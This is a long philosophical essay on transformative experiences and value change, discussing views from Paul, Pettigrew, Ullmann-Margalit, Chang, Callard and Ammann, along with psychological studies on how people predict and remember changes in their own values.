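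Pettigrew therefore proposes the matching intervals solution, in which a person matches each change in her values to a difference between two of her present values. Suppose a child-free person scores her present life at 10, the same life without her job at 5, and being a parent at 4. She judges that having a child would raise her valuation of being a parent by as much as losing her job would now lower the value of her life, which is 5 points. As a parent, she would then score being a parent at 4 + 5 = 9. She also judges that her valuation of child-free life would fall by the difference she now sees between being healthy and being chronically ill, which is 8 points. As a parent, she would then score child-free life at 10 − 8 = 2. Two such matches are enough to fix both the zero and the unit of the parent's scale.

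This is less demanding than asking her how intense her desires are in absolute terms. But she still has to know how far her valuations would move, and before a transformative experience that may be as hard as the empathy Harsanyi asked for. A parent could attempt the comparison from memory, and a prospective parent could collect such judgements from parents. In a 2022 review of Pettigrew's book, Paul questioned whether such comparisons between a person's selves are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that some empirical work, especially on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare, suggests that these comparisons are difficult.

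The philosopher R.A. Briggs, whom Pettigrew credits with first raising the problem of comparing one person's selves, takes a different view of which preferences matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Briggs gives a person's actual preferences priority over those she would have had if things had gone differently, but doesn't favour her present preferences over her future ones. This captures much of what people mean by prudence. A young woman should save for the old woman she will be, but needn't consider what she would have wanted if she had become a banker.

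Briggs's proposal is harder to apply when the choice determines which preferences will be actual. Suppose that merely possible preferences count for nothing, and that a person's two actual selves have equal weight. If the child-free person stays as she is, both of her actual selves prefer staying. If she has a child, her actual selves disagree, and having the child wins by 6.5 to 6 on the original scores. Either choice then has the support of the preferences she will actually have, which is the same problem as when Aneri could be glad of either job. The proposal also still needs a common scale whenever a person's actual selves disagree.

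### Are future selves other people?

Paul's other, deeper criticism in the 2022 review, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Pettigrew's method treats future selves like third parties. A mother choosing a holiday for three children has to be fair to each of them, but she won't become one of them. Someone deciding whether to become a parent is asking whether to become that future self, and being fair to both her present and future selves may not answer that question.

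Pettigrew's book contains material for a reply. He argues that when a person changes deeply, we should think of them as a group of different selves, and he points out that people already talk this way when they say "I was a different person then". He also explains why the self in charge should care about the others. In his example, a kidnapper lets only one member of a group make decisions at a time, and the members take turns. Whoever is deciding should consider what the others want, even if she doesn't share their preferences. A person's selves are in a similar position, because control passes from one to the next over time.

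Pettigrew can add that a person needn't treat her selves as impartially as a judge would treat strangers. He follows Parfit in thinking that we should give more weight to the selves with whom we have closer psychological connections.

This makes the group seem less like a collection of strangers, but it doesn't fully answer Paul. The more an experience changes a person's values, the weaker this connection is, so a self produced by a deeply transformative experience would tend to get little weight, even though that is the self the person is trying to decide about.

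### What past selves are owed

Past selves are in the group too, although many philosophers would give them no weight. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what you wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Her values recently changed, and she now wants to study particle physics. On the day a university offers her a place, some friends ask her to join their band.

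Pettigrew compares Blandine to Roshni, whose late grandmother put aside painting and country walks to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give those hopes some weight, and he thinks Blandine can do the same for her earlier self. He goes further and argues that someone who has justly benefited from another's sacrifice is obliged to give that person's preferences some weight, and more if the sacrifice was greater.

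The weight given to past selves could matter in a close decision. Suppose that Blandine and her future selves score physics at 10 and the band at 7, while her past selves scored them 2 and 10. The band wins if her past selves have more than 3/11 (about 27%) of the total weight.

To prevent people from doing favours to create debts, Pettigrew doesn't count an act as a sacrifice if its aim was to get something in return. If the grandmother taught Roshni so that she would go to university, the teaching was an investment, and Roshni owes her nothing under this principle. If the grandmother wanted Roshni to be able to choose, it was a sacrifice. In Blandine's case, this seems to exclude most past selves with a strong ambition, because people usually practise an instrument to become musicians, not to keep their options open. The obligation to consider one's past values may therefore be rare, even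 if doing so is often permissible.

Another case seems to favour past selves but may not involve a change of values at all. Bill has been an atheist all his life and is proud of facing death without religion. On his deathbed, terrified, he wants a priest. Those who think he shouldn't call one might say that his past values outweigh his present ones. Pettigrew thinks it more likely that Bill still has his old values and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who finds God while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà* in the Vatican and is fatally injured on the way home. If she asks for a priest, few people would want to refuse her on behalf of her former self.

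### Who sets the weights

The present self sets the weights, and Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how she does it. He mostly offers considerations, and the few requirements he defends, such as the debt to past selves, are closer to moral ones. He doesn't require her to weight her selves equally, because equal weights would make some people feel alienated from their own decisions. If each year of life counted as one self, for example, a woman with fifty years ahead of her would have to give her present values about 2% of the weight, and less once her past selves were counted.

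This restores much of the earlier self's authority. Suppose, on Pettigrew's definition and the doubled scale, that the child-free person gives her present self a weight of 0.9. Changing then scores 5.4 against 10 for staying, so she stays. The parent she might have become could think 0.2 a fairer weight for the child-free self, and changing would then score 15.2. The two selves, who already disagreed about how to live, now also disagree about how much each should count. A third party could propose equal weights, but would have to argue that selves with so little in common should count equally.

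Pettigrew's distinction between local and global utilities is meant to answer the objection that the formula is just a more complicated way of giving the earlier self what she wants. According to this objection, if she cares about her future values, that concern is already part of her present ones, and if she doesn't, she can set the other weights to zero. With the distinction, a woman can value child-free life above everything else and still believe that she ought to take account of a later self who won't, as the person in charge of the kidnapped group ought to consider the others. She then has a reason to count values she doesn't share, which she wouldn't have if the decision depended only on her present values. But the distinction doesn't determine how much she should count them.

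Her decision about the weights isn't final either, because each later self becomes the present one and can set them again. A person who favours the selves closest to her may prefer one option at thirty and reverse that preference at forty. Critics point out that such reversals can lead her to make a series of choices that leaves her worse off at some times, and better off at none, than another series she could have chosen. Pettigrew accepts this but denies that it makes her irrational. The young Russian could therefore use weights that favour his ideals when he signs away his land, and different weights when he asks for it back in middle age, without misapplying the formula either time.

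## The view that neither self's approval settles the matter

In a note in *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who put off having children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. Eventually he had a child and became boring too, as he had feared, but he was happy and approved of what he had become. Ullmann-Margalit wonders how anyone could assess whether he chose rightly: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

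Pettigrew thinks the man should weigh the values of both selves. Other philosophers doubt that either self's approval, or any combination of the two, could show that his new values are better. Some think he has no way to judge those values when he has to choose, so he must choose on some other basis. Others think what matters is how his values changed.

### Big decisions and small steps

Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but breaks down for very small and very large ones. *Opting*, an earlier version of the paper from 1984–85, describes a person as "opting" when her choice has four features. It is likely to transform her beliefs and desires. She can't reverse it, or could do so only at a prohibitive sacrifice. She knows both of these things and believes she has a real choice. Finally, the option she rejects keeps a "shadow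 presence" in her life, and she may use it to measure how well her life has gone. One possible example is a gifted teenager choosing between becoming a concert pianist and a physicist.

Ullmann-Margalit uses the term "rationality base" for the beliefs and desires a person reasons from when she chooses. Decision theory can handle some changes to this base. If she learns one new fact, we can calculate how her other beliefs should shift. But opting changes how she organizes her experience and what she treats as evidence, much as a drawing seen as a duck can suddenly look like a rabbit. She can't work out the new base from the old one, which is all she has to reason with. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) quotes a later passage in which Ullmann-Margalit calls opting "a gamble on one's future self".

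Like Pettigrew's woman who knew all about adoption, the man who became boring foresaw his new preferences, but he could still judge the choice by his old preferences or his new ones.

Ullmann-Margalit doesn't conclude that people who opt are irrational, because that would require a rational way of opting that they had failed to follow. She thinks they may still be able to act reasonably by starting with a smaller, more ordinary decision. Someone unsure about marrying can live with her partner first. Someone offered a professorship in a country he has never visited can teach there for a term, and then bring his family for a year, before he accepts. According to the Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions*, researchers have proposed a similar strategy called testing the waters.

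Small steps protect people well against mistakes of fact, such as misjudging how cold the winters are, but less well against gradual changes of value. After a year abroad, the professor may no longer feel that he faces a momentous choice, either because he has learned what he needed to know or because he has already become someone who belongs there. Some choices, such as having a child, can't be made in small steps at all.

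In the 2006 paper, Ullmann-Margalit adds that reasons always come from within some framework, so nobody can have reasons for choosing the framework itself. Just as you can't justify deduction without using deduction, you can't justify the choice to be moral by appealing to moral reasons. Ben-Menahem objects that a person's values aren't like the axioms of a deductive system. She thinks they are more like a scientific theory, which people can test by its consequences. People have given up communism, or life on a kibbutz, because they saw its results, which they could judge by values they already had.

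This reply is convincing when someone's present values lead to results she dislikes. But it does more to explain why she should give up those values than which ones she should adopt instead, since a disillusioned communist could become a liberal or a monk. It also offers little help to the man who feared becoming boring, because nothing had gone wrong with his life without children.

### Choosing in order to find out

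Paul agrees that the person choosing can't compare the two lives by what they would be like. Later approval won't help either, because you will be happy with your choice whether you become a vampire or refuse, as she points out in her *Reply to Symposiasts*.

You can know whether you want to find out who you would become. Under Paul's proposal, which she calls choosing for revelation, you assign a value to discovering what being a vampire is like and how it changes you, since you can't assign one to being a vampire. *Choosing to be changed* quotes her condition that, to choose rationally, "you must prefer to discover whether and how your preferences will change". To refuse the experience rationally, you must prefer not to discover this.

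The same paper applies the proposal to Julia, a doctor who has always lived and worked in a small English town and is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what the work would be like or how it would change her. If she values new experiences and wants to find out who she would become through them, it is rational for her to go, on Paul's account.

Discovery doesn't help Ullmann-Margalit's teenager choose between music and physics, though. Either life would transform her, and in either she would find out who she becomes. The prospect of discovery can be a reason to choose a new life, or to keep the present one, but it isn't a reason to choose one new life over another unless one offers more to discover. We might try to measure that using research on "psychological richness", which Sunstein draws on in writing about choices of this kind. People get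 psychological richness from varied experiences, including ones that alter their values. But even if music offered a richer life than physics, a musician's values wouldn't necessarily be better than a physicist's.

Revelation also leaves out other people. *Choosing to be changed* argues that you shouldn't be satisfied if an expectant mother said she became pregnant to discover what being a parent is like. You would expect her to mention wanting to love and care for someone. Few people would be pleased to learn that their spouse had married them to find out what marriage was like. The paper also reports Shupe's objection that when parents decide whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant, what the implant will be like for the child matters most, however much the parents value discovery.

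Paul can accept much of this. She claims only that discovery is the reason to use if you want to choose by what your future experience will be like, not that it is the only good reason for a transformative choice. *Choosing to be changed* recommends relying mainly on the commitments a person already endorses, with discovery perhaps breaking a tie. Julia has a good reason to go to Syria because she cares about being a doctor and helping people in need, whatever the work turns out to be like. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the decision to the earlier self.

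In a passage of her book that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul writes that even choices that bring hardship "are not without revelation". If so, people who choose an experience for what it will reveal get that revelation whether they change for the better or the worse, so getting it doesn't show that the change was good.

### Committing to a life

Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. She thinks people often misunderstand why choices are hard by assuming that if neither of two careers is better, the two must be equally good. If a career in law and a career in philosophy were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice, and often it doesn't seem to.

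When two options are on a par, their merits don't settle the choice. Chang claims that a person can then create a further reason by committing to one of them. Similarly, if you commit to a partner, his needs give you reasons to act that a stranger's equally pressing needs don't. In *Resolving to Create a New You*, a 2015 article in The New York Times, Chang applies the idea to leaving a secure job to start a business, and to taking in a parent with Alzheimer's instead of paying for a nursing home. She advises asking what kind of person you can commit to being.

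Commitment avoids two of the problems with discovery. The teenager can choose between music and physics by committing herself to one of them. Commitment also allows a choice to be about other people. *Choosing to be changed* quotes Chang's remark that the choice to have a child is mainly about whether to bring someone into your life and the world, not about what you will experience.

Chang's view may seem to make justification too easy. If committing to something creates a reason for it, the pacifist could commit himself to murder and so give himself a reason to take the pill. Chang can answer that commitment creates a reason only when a person's other reasons leave the choice open, and that the pacifist's don't. But people may disagree about when a choice is open. Before he had a child, the man in Ullmann-Margalit's story thought a boring life was worse than his own, and afterwards he may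 have thought it was better.

Suppose he was wrong both times, and the two lives were on a par. By committing himself to fatherhood, he would have gained a reason to live as a father, but he would have gained an equally good reason to live without children if he had committed himself to that. Like Carlsmith's idea that in some choices we create a standard instead of trying to meet one, Chang's account can explain why a person is right to stand by her new life, but it gives her no reason to think her new values are better than her old ones.

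### Learning to care about music

Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, that nobody can acquire a new value just by approving of it. When I ask whether something is worth valuing, I can answer only with the values I already have. I might notice that they don't fit together, as when a feminist concludes that she ought to care about a kind of political activism that doesn't interest her. But she has learned only that she isn't as she should be, and she still doesn't care about the activism.

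A person could set out to change herself, as people who value their health join a gym hoping to come to like exercise. Callard thinks this leads to a dilemma, which she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values the person already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, she didn't bring about the change herself.

Callard escapes the dilemma by reversing the usual relation between the two selves. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) illustrates the idea with someone who signs up for a music appreciation class. She must care a little about classical music to have enrolled, but she is taking the class because she doesn't yet grasp what is good about it. Callard calls this kind of reason for enrolling proleptic. Part of it makes sense to the student now, perhaps because she is curious or envies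 a friend who comes out of concerts looking happy. The rest will be clear only to the listener she is trying to become.

A music student listens to a string quartet, gets bored, and listens again. Her teacher tells her to follow the cello, and she begins to hear something she had missed. She is trying to get it right without knowing exactly what that would be. If she satisfied her curiosity and the music still bored her, she would probably feel that she had failed. Callard calls this work aspiration and describes it as a form of learning. A teacher can help but can't do it for her.

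On this account, the later self has authority over the earlier one. The student's present desires cause her to change, so nothing has to work backwards in time, but whether her efforts succeed depends on the standards of the listener she has not yet become. This differs from deciding by later approval because the student is trying to acquire the later values and refines her idea of them as she goes, whereas Harman's army recruit would be glad she joined even if she had never tried to become tougher.

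It is less clear which later self the student should look up to. The class might turn her into someone who loves Schubert, or into a snob who mostly enjoys despising people who don't. Each later self would judge the student's early efforts by her own standard and might conclude that they were on the right track. A young man who admires gangsters can also struggle to overcome his squeamishness, learn from older members of the gang, and slowly come to see violence as they do. His reasons seem to have the same two parts as the student's. Someone could object that he isn't learning to value anything, because violence isn't worth valuing. That may be right, but then the student's change is good partly because the music is worth valuing.

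### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In 2023, Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, published an account of value change that draws on Callard. She asks whether a change was legitimate, roughly as we might ask whether a government came to power properly, apart from whether it governs well. She sets aside whether the new values are good, because someone who changes her values also changes what she would use to judge them.

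Three of Ammann's cases end with someone who loves jazz:

- Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he loves it.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it.
- Finley had no view about jazz until a website began recommending videos about it, and a few weeks later is obsessed.

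Since all three acquire the same value, whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she acquired it. Ammann's criterion is self-determination, which depends on how far the person actively brought the change about and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time. The cult exploited Elsa's psychology to undermine her ability to stop, even if she went to the first meetings freely. Ammann finds Finley's case mixed. Finley never set out to love jazz, and such sites serve their owners' commercial interests and can encourage compulsive watching, but this is still far from what the cult did to Elsa. Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point, not a complete theory.

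Requiring legitimacy rules out some changes that many people would welcome. Ammann imagines a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. She thinks pressing it would be illegitimate unless everyone affected somehow had the chance to back out. She accepts that insisting on legitimacy means missing some good changes, because she thinks giving it up would risk much worse. In some working notes, Catherine Brewer similarly distinguishes thinking that changes of value are usually good from thinking that "this particular process is one you should submit to".

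Ammann also thinks it can be wrong to prevent legitimate change. A society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might alter their values would deprive them of an important freedom. But people can lose the ability to change even if nobody forbids anything. Ammann describes one way this happens, which she takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen and calls value collapse:

1. People notice what they care about. Someone who values curiosity tends to spot it in others.
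2. A measure such as a grade average makes a value precise, and so draws a sharper line between what to notice and what to ignore.
3. The measure leaves something out. Grades capture little of a student's wisdom or curiosity.
4. Since she now pays less attention to these things, she has fewer chances to notice that the measure leaves them out.
5. The value she can measure comes to dominate her decisions, and the others fade.

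Ammann accepts some measurement. Without grades, it would be hard to compare a student's work in mathematics with her work in history. But a student can come to care only about her grades. She is free to change course, yet she never comes across a reason to, and she would approve of her priorities if asked. Self-determination therefore requires being able to notice reasons to change course, as well as being free to act on them.

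### Conversion, indoctrination and parenthood

In the New Testament, Saul is on his way to Damascus to arrest Christians when a light blinds him and a voice asks why he is persecuting Jesus. Within days he is preaching the religion he had tried to destroy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as more than a change of belief, because it completely altered how he lived. A paper on religious disagreement that L.A. Paul co-wrote makes the similar but more general point that believers and sceptics differ in their ways of being a person as well as in their beliefs.

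Saul hadn't aspired to become a Christian, and he had no chance to slow or stop the change, so his conversion seems to fail Ammann's test. Ullmann-Margalit wouldn't count it as opting either. Converts typically feel they have no choice, and afterwards they regard their old lives as wrong or wicked. She thinks causes and motives usually explain conversions better than reasons do.

Yet if Saul really encountered Jesus, he learned an important fact, and his existing devotion to God gave him every reason to change. His conversion would then largely correct a mistake, and it would hardly matter that he couldn't refuse it. If he had a seizure instead, he had no such reason, even though the change would have been just as sudden and felt the same.

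A defender of the process views could look at what happened after the experience. Ben-Menahem describes a teenager who discovers that her mother, whom she respects, secretly eats on a holy fast day. The shock may start a train of thought that ends in a reasoned decision to give up her faith, even though the shock itself isn't an argument. Saul could also have spent years testing what he had come to believe. But he would have tested it as a convert, whereas the teenager begins to doubt her religion while she still holds its values.

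Slow indoctrination raises the opposite difficulty. Suppose a lonely student accepts an invitation to dinner at a commune. She likes the people, joins their study group, and then spends a summer with them. Two years later she has given them her savings and stopped speaking to her parents. She approved of every step, and for most of that time she could have left. Like the music student, she had an inkling that these people understood something she didn't, and she worked hard to see it as they did. She also followed Ullmann-Margalit's advice to take small steps.

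Ullmann-Margalit calls it drifting when a person knows that she is making decisions but never sees any of them as big. She cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can lock themselves into a career or a marriage without ever making a definite decision about it. They also reported a study that found the same pattern in the careers of lawbreakers. Ullmann-Margalit adds that the drifter may be deceiving herself if an informed observer could have seen where her decisions were leading.

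Ammann could say that the commune gradually took away the student's ability to change course. If each step makes her 10% less likely to listen to a friend's warning, one step hardly matters, but after ten she is only about a third as likely to listen as she was at the start (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A test of whether she could still turn back therefore has to cover the whole sequence.

This is a good reason to call the change illegitimate, and it doesn't depend on whether the student approves. But a nun also gives up her possessions, sees less of her family, and becomes less receptive to worldly advice. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know whether the commune deceived the student, and perhaps whether what it taught her was worth learning.

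Parenthood is a hard case for Ammann's criterion because most people think it is an acceptable way to change. Many parents choose it, but once the child exists they can't go back, and they have little control over how it affects them. Paul says that for some people being a parent comes as a surprise, but the process "re-forms them" so that they welcome the changes. Someone could say the same about Elsa and the cult.

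One reply is that parents agree beforehand to a process they know they can't stop, as a patient agrees to an operation. But people who become parents by accident didn't agree to it, and their love for their children seems no less legitimate. A better reply is that a child is worth loving. Jazz may be worth loving too, but the cult's methods could have made Elsa love almost anything. A parent's attachment is more selective, although Harman's cases suggest that it forms whether or not having the child was a good decision.

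### Who approves of the process?

Process views are meant to avoid relying on either self's verdict on the new values. But they may still depend on someone's verdict on the process, in which case we again have to ask whose verdict counts. The student approved of dinners and discussion before she joined the commune, and after two years there she is grateful for how it changed her. An idealized self might be a better judge of the process, but as with Greenie and Clare, there may be several who disagree.

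Ammann's criterion doesn't mention approval. Nobody's opinion can change whether Elsa took drugs or whether she could have left. Ammann's own arguments suggest two different reasons why these facts should matter.

One argument for protecting self-determination comes from Ammann, who appeals to John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. Ammann argues that they would protect everyone's freedom to develop their own values. This is a kind of idealized endorsement, but it requires less of the idealized selves than Railton did, because they have to agree only on rules for changing their values. People with very different values might agree on such rules, though a devoted member of Elsa's cult might not.

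The other answer comes from Mill, who argued that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and so should keep the freedom to change their minds. This argument doesn't rely on anyone's approval of the process, but it assumes that people can be wrong about value and that free people are more likely to discover their mistakes. If so, a good process matters largely because of the values it tends to lead to.

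Someone could also hold that self-determination is valuable in itself, wherever it leads, but this is a claim about which values are correct. Suppose a woman's new religion teaches her to prefer obedience to self-determination, and she is content with how she came to believe it. Anyone who still thought self-determination mattered more would have to say she was mistaken.

### If some values are correct

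Realists about value think that some things are worth caring about whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a change of values is an improvement when it brings a person closer to caring about what matters. A man who stops believing that women shouldn't vote improves because women should be able to vote. Neither his earlier disapproval of the change nor his later approval determines whether it is an improvement. Both are evidence about that, though his earlier disapproval is misleading.

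Realists can also explain why the process matters, because the way a person changed affects how much we can learn from her approval. The table uses invented numbers and starts, as in the pacifist's pill case, from a 50% chance that the change is for the better.

| How the values changed | Chance of approval if the change is for the better | Chance of approval if it is for the worse | Confidence in the change after approval |
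|---|---|---|---|
| Patient learning | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Strong attachment | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Thorough indoctrination | 99% | 99% | 50% |

The music student's approval is good evidence because she could have found after a year that there was less to hear than she had hoped. Parents' gladness is only weak evidence, as in Harman's cases, and the gratitude of the commune members and the pacifist is no evidence.

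Critics will object that a person can judge how close her values are to the correct ones only by using the values she already has. Realists can reply that people similarly can check their factual beliefs only by using other beliefs, and that this doesn't make the facts a matter of opinion.

Ben-Menahem describes how such checking might go. Someone who enjoys meat and has no scruples about eating it learns how much raising cattle harms the environment, and becomes a vegetarian. If she grew up in a religion that demands animal sacrifices, she may then have reason to leave it too. She relies on some of her values throughout. But the process starts with a new fact, so the case is partly a correction. If two people agree on the facts and each has consistent values that conflict with the other's, a realist can say that at least one of them is mistaken without being able to say which.

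Realists don't have to judge every change to be for the better or for the worse. They could say that friends and family are both worth caring about, so the woman who adopts and comes to prefer her family has changed in neither direction. In that case, neither self's approval is evidence of an improvement, because there wasn't one. She may still have to decide how to live, and Chang's commitments or Pettigrew's weights could help her do so.

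Even if some values are correct, it doesn't follow that anyone may impose them. If it is better to want peace than war, Ammann's button would improve the values of everyone who now wants war. A realist who welcomed the result could still think that whoever pressed the button had wronged the people it changed.

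## What psychology shows about foresight and hindsight

A woman who turns down parenthood because she expects to be bored could be wrong about that, and a mother who says her life has improved could be wrong about how it compares with the one she remembers. Psychologists have tested how accurately people predict changes in themselves and how fairly they look back on them. Most of this research follows ordinary change over months or years, and little of it concerns experiences that are transformative in Paul's sense. But it bears on how far we should trust the earlier self's forecasts, and on whether later approval is a sign that a change was good.

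### Predicting one's own values

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports the best-known studies, which surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. For the study of values, the researchers recruited 2,717 adults through the website of a French television programme. Everyone rated how important ten values were to them, including security, success and hedonism. Some people were then randomly chosen to answer again as they would have ten years earlier, while the rest answered as they expected to in ten years' time.

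Quoidbach and colleagues compared how much change each age group expected over the next decade with how much people ten years older reported over the last one. For example, they compared the predictions of 28-year-olds with the memories of 38-year-olds. People predicted less change than the older group reported. The gap shrank with age but remained among people over 50. Two larger surveys found the same pattern for personality and for preferences such as favourite food. The researchers concluded that people of all ages think they have only recently become who they will always be.

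They also tried to show that this mistake costs people money. Some of 170 adults said they would pay an average of 129 dollars now to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of 80 dollars to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubts that the comparison is fair. People looking back may have disliked the band's later albums or already seen it many times, while people looking ahead might reasonably hope that its best work is still to come.

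A more basic problem with asking for specific predictions is that you can expect to change without knowing how. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made this objection, as Berreby reports in a post for Big Think. Suppose each of your five favourite things has a 30% chance of being different in ten years. If someone asks about them one at a time, you should say "the same" every time, because that is 70% likely to be right. You would then have predicted no changes, although you should expect one or two and there is an 83% chance of at least one (1 − 0.7⁵).

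Quoidbach and colleagues had people answer these questions on a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and then reduced the answers to two categories. On the full scale, which gives people some room to express doubt, the effect was about a third as large. But they also asked 1,163 people just how much they had changed "as a person" over the last decade or expected to change over the next. People again expected less change than older people remembered, and uncertainty about the direction of change can't explain that.

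The remaining doubt is whether 38-year-olds remember more change than they went through, in which case the 28-year-olds' predictions may be right. For personality, the researchers checked this against 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. That group changed about as much as people in the French sample remembered changing, and more than the French sample predicted. But the two groups took different tests, and the researchers had no such check for values. As Jarrett points out, the values study leaves open the problems of memory and direction.

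### Following the same people

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) followed 155 American college students over a year, and 203 students over the four months in which they graduated. The students rated their personalities and values at the start and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers.

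On average, they changed more than they had predicted. They also changed more than they remembered, which goes against the idea that memory is roughly accurate and only foresight fails. But part of the measured change may be noise. A student whose openness stays exactly the same might put the slider at 57 one December and 64 the next, and the researchers would record a change of 7 points. Her prediction doesn't include this noise because she makes it in the same sitting as her first rating. It may be relevant that the one measure that didn't fit the pattern was a ten-item personality test, which gave more consistent results on retesting than the five-item version.

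About half of the students in the first study ended the year with lower personality scores. Their scores fell by 12 points on average on a 100-point scale, though they had expected a gain of almost 4. Those whose scores rose gained 13 points on average and had expected almost 8. The pattern was similar for values, with people allowing for getting better but hardly at all for getting worse.

This depends on what counts as better. Molouki and colleagues asked a separate group of 100 people how they would feel if each trait or value became stronger or weaker. The group said they would be pleased by an increase in every personality trait and in nine of the ten values, so the researchers counted increases as improvements. By this measure, a student who came to care more about power, pleasure and tradition had improved. The second study also made the later self the judge, by asking the students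 at the end which of their changes were for the better, and the overall pattern was the same.

Even so, the finding matters for anyone who consents in advance to open-ended growth. A student who goes to university prepared to accept whatever values she ends up with is probably imagining a wiser version of herself. If she is like the students in these studies, she has given little thought to becoming lazier or less kind.

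Expecting to stay the same is sometimes the right prediction. According to *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but didn't expect to become more so over the next ten. A review of earlier research had found that openness rises until adolescence and then levels off until old age, so the young adults may have based their prediction about openness on knowledge of how people develop. Quoidbach and colleagues might instead call the difference between past and expected change an illusion.

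People seem to underestimate how much personality changes in general. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated the five main personality traits among the most stable. In data on 166,971 people in four countries, these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction or self-esteem, and often more. Of the 32 characteristics the researchers measured on numerical scales, the importance of religion changed least in total, and it is also the closest on their list to a core value.

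Wright and colleagues measured changes in the average person at each age, which may not show whether an individual's values are more stable than her personality. If as many people found religion at 40 as lost it, the average wouldn't move, even though every one of them had changed profoundly. A prospective convert can't use figures like these to work out how likely she is to convert.

### Options that are hard to evaluate

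Someone facing a transformative choice also has to decide which considerations to take seriously, and some are much easier to assess than others. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee showed how this affects people's judgments, using two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one ($24 against $20), but people who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary without another to compare it with.

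The evaluability bias is the tendency to give too little weight to whatever is hard to assess. Zoh, Paul and Crockett apply it to transformative choices in a 2024 paper, *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions*. Someone thinking about having a child can easily estimate the cost of childcare and the effect on her career, but not what it would be like to love that child. The bias may lead her to decide largely on money and career, even though she believes that love matters more.

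Hsee's buyers corrected their mistake once they could compare the two dictionaries directly. If Paul is right about epistemic transformation, a prospective parent can't compare life with and without a child in the same way.

The bias is a reason for an earlier self to distrust how she weighs the options, but she can't tell from it which option she has undervalued. She might dismiss the joys of parenthood because she can't imagine them, or dismiss its loneliness for the same reason.

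### Looking back on an earlier life

The later self's authority depends on remembering the old life fairly. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) tested this with 2,390 American adults who rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions, about nine years apart. On the second occasion, they also rated how their lives had been ten years earlier and how they expected them to be ten years later.

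On average, participants rated their current satisfaction with life at 7.98 and estimated that it had been 7.45 ten years earlier. When first surveyed, they had rated it 7.91. They believed their lives had improved by about half a point, although their ratings had barely changed. People under 60 accounted for most of this error, while those over 60 remembered their past satisfaction fairly accurately.

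This could mean that people misremember their old lives as worse than they were, or that they judge those lives by their present standards, since they were asked how they would rate them now. Suppose a woman rated her life an 8 when she was 35. At 45, she remembers exactly how content she was, but her values have changed and she now thinks she was wasting her time, so she gives those years a 6. The ratings would be the same whether she had discovered something about her old life, had merely adapted to her new one, or had forgotten how happy she was.

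Molouki and colleagues found less of this bias. In their first study, the students remembered more improvement than their ratings showed, but in the second they didn't, and across all the measures there was no consistent error in either direction. The two sets of results are compatible, because people may exaggerate their improvement more readily over ten years than over four months, and may misjudge how good their lives were more readily than how much they valued security.

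Harris and Busseri also present their study as evidence against the end of history illusion. When people predicted how much their life satisfaction would change, 38% were about right, 26% expected too much change and 36% too little. Harris and Busseri stress that most people were either about right or expected too much, but more people expected too little than too much. Life satisfaction is also not a value, since someone can become much happier while caring about the same things.

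### Parents and regret

Parenthood is the standard example in this debate, and there is evidence that it changes what people value. Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018), in *Value change in men and women entering parenthood*, found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values, a group that includes security, conformity and tradition. But a shift in ratings doesn't show why a mother now cares more about security. She would rate it higher if she had discovered how fragile a small child's life is and how much that matters, but also if she had adjusted to a life in which taking risks has worse consequences.

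Most parents, but not all, say they are glad they had children. In *How many parents regret having children and how it is linked to their personality and health*, Piotrowski (2021) reported that about 14% of parents in one Polish sample and 11% in another regretted having children. Parenthood is therefore unlike the pacifist's pill, which guarantees approval. Because some parents disapprove, the approval of the others might be informative.

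How strongly later approval supports the view that a change was good depends on how often people approve of changes for the worse. Surveys of regret can't measure this, because researchers would first have to establish whose change was for the worse. The parents who regret having children may also be those whom parenthood never transformed. A man who still values free evenings above everything, and no longer has any, has good reason to regret his choice. If so, approval or regret would mainly show whether a parent's values had changed. The survey percentages would be the same whether parenthood improved people's values or only made them fond of their situation.

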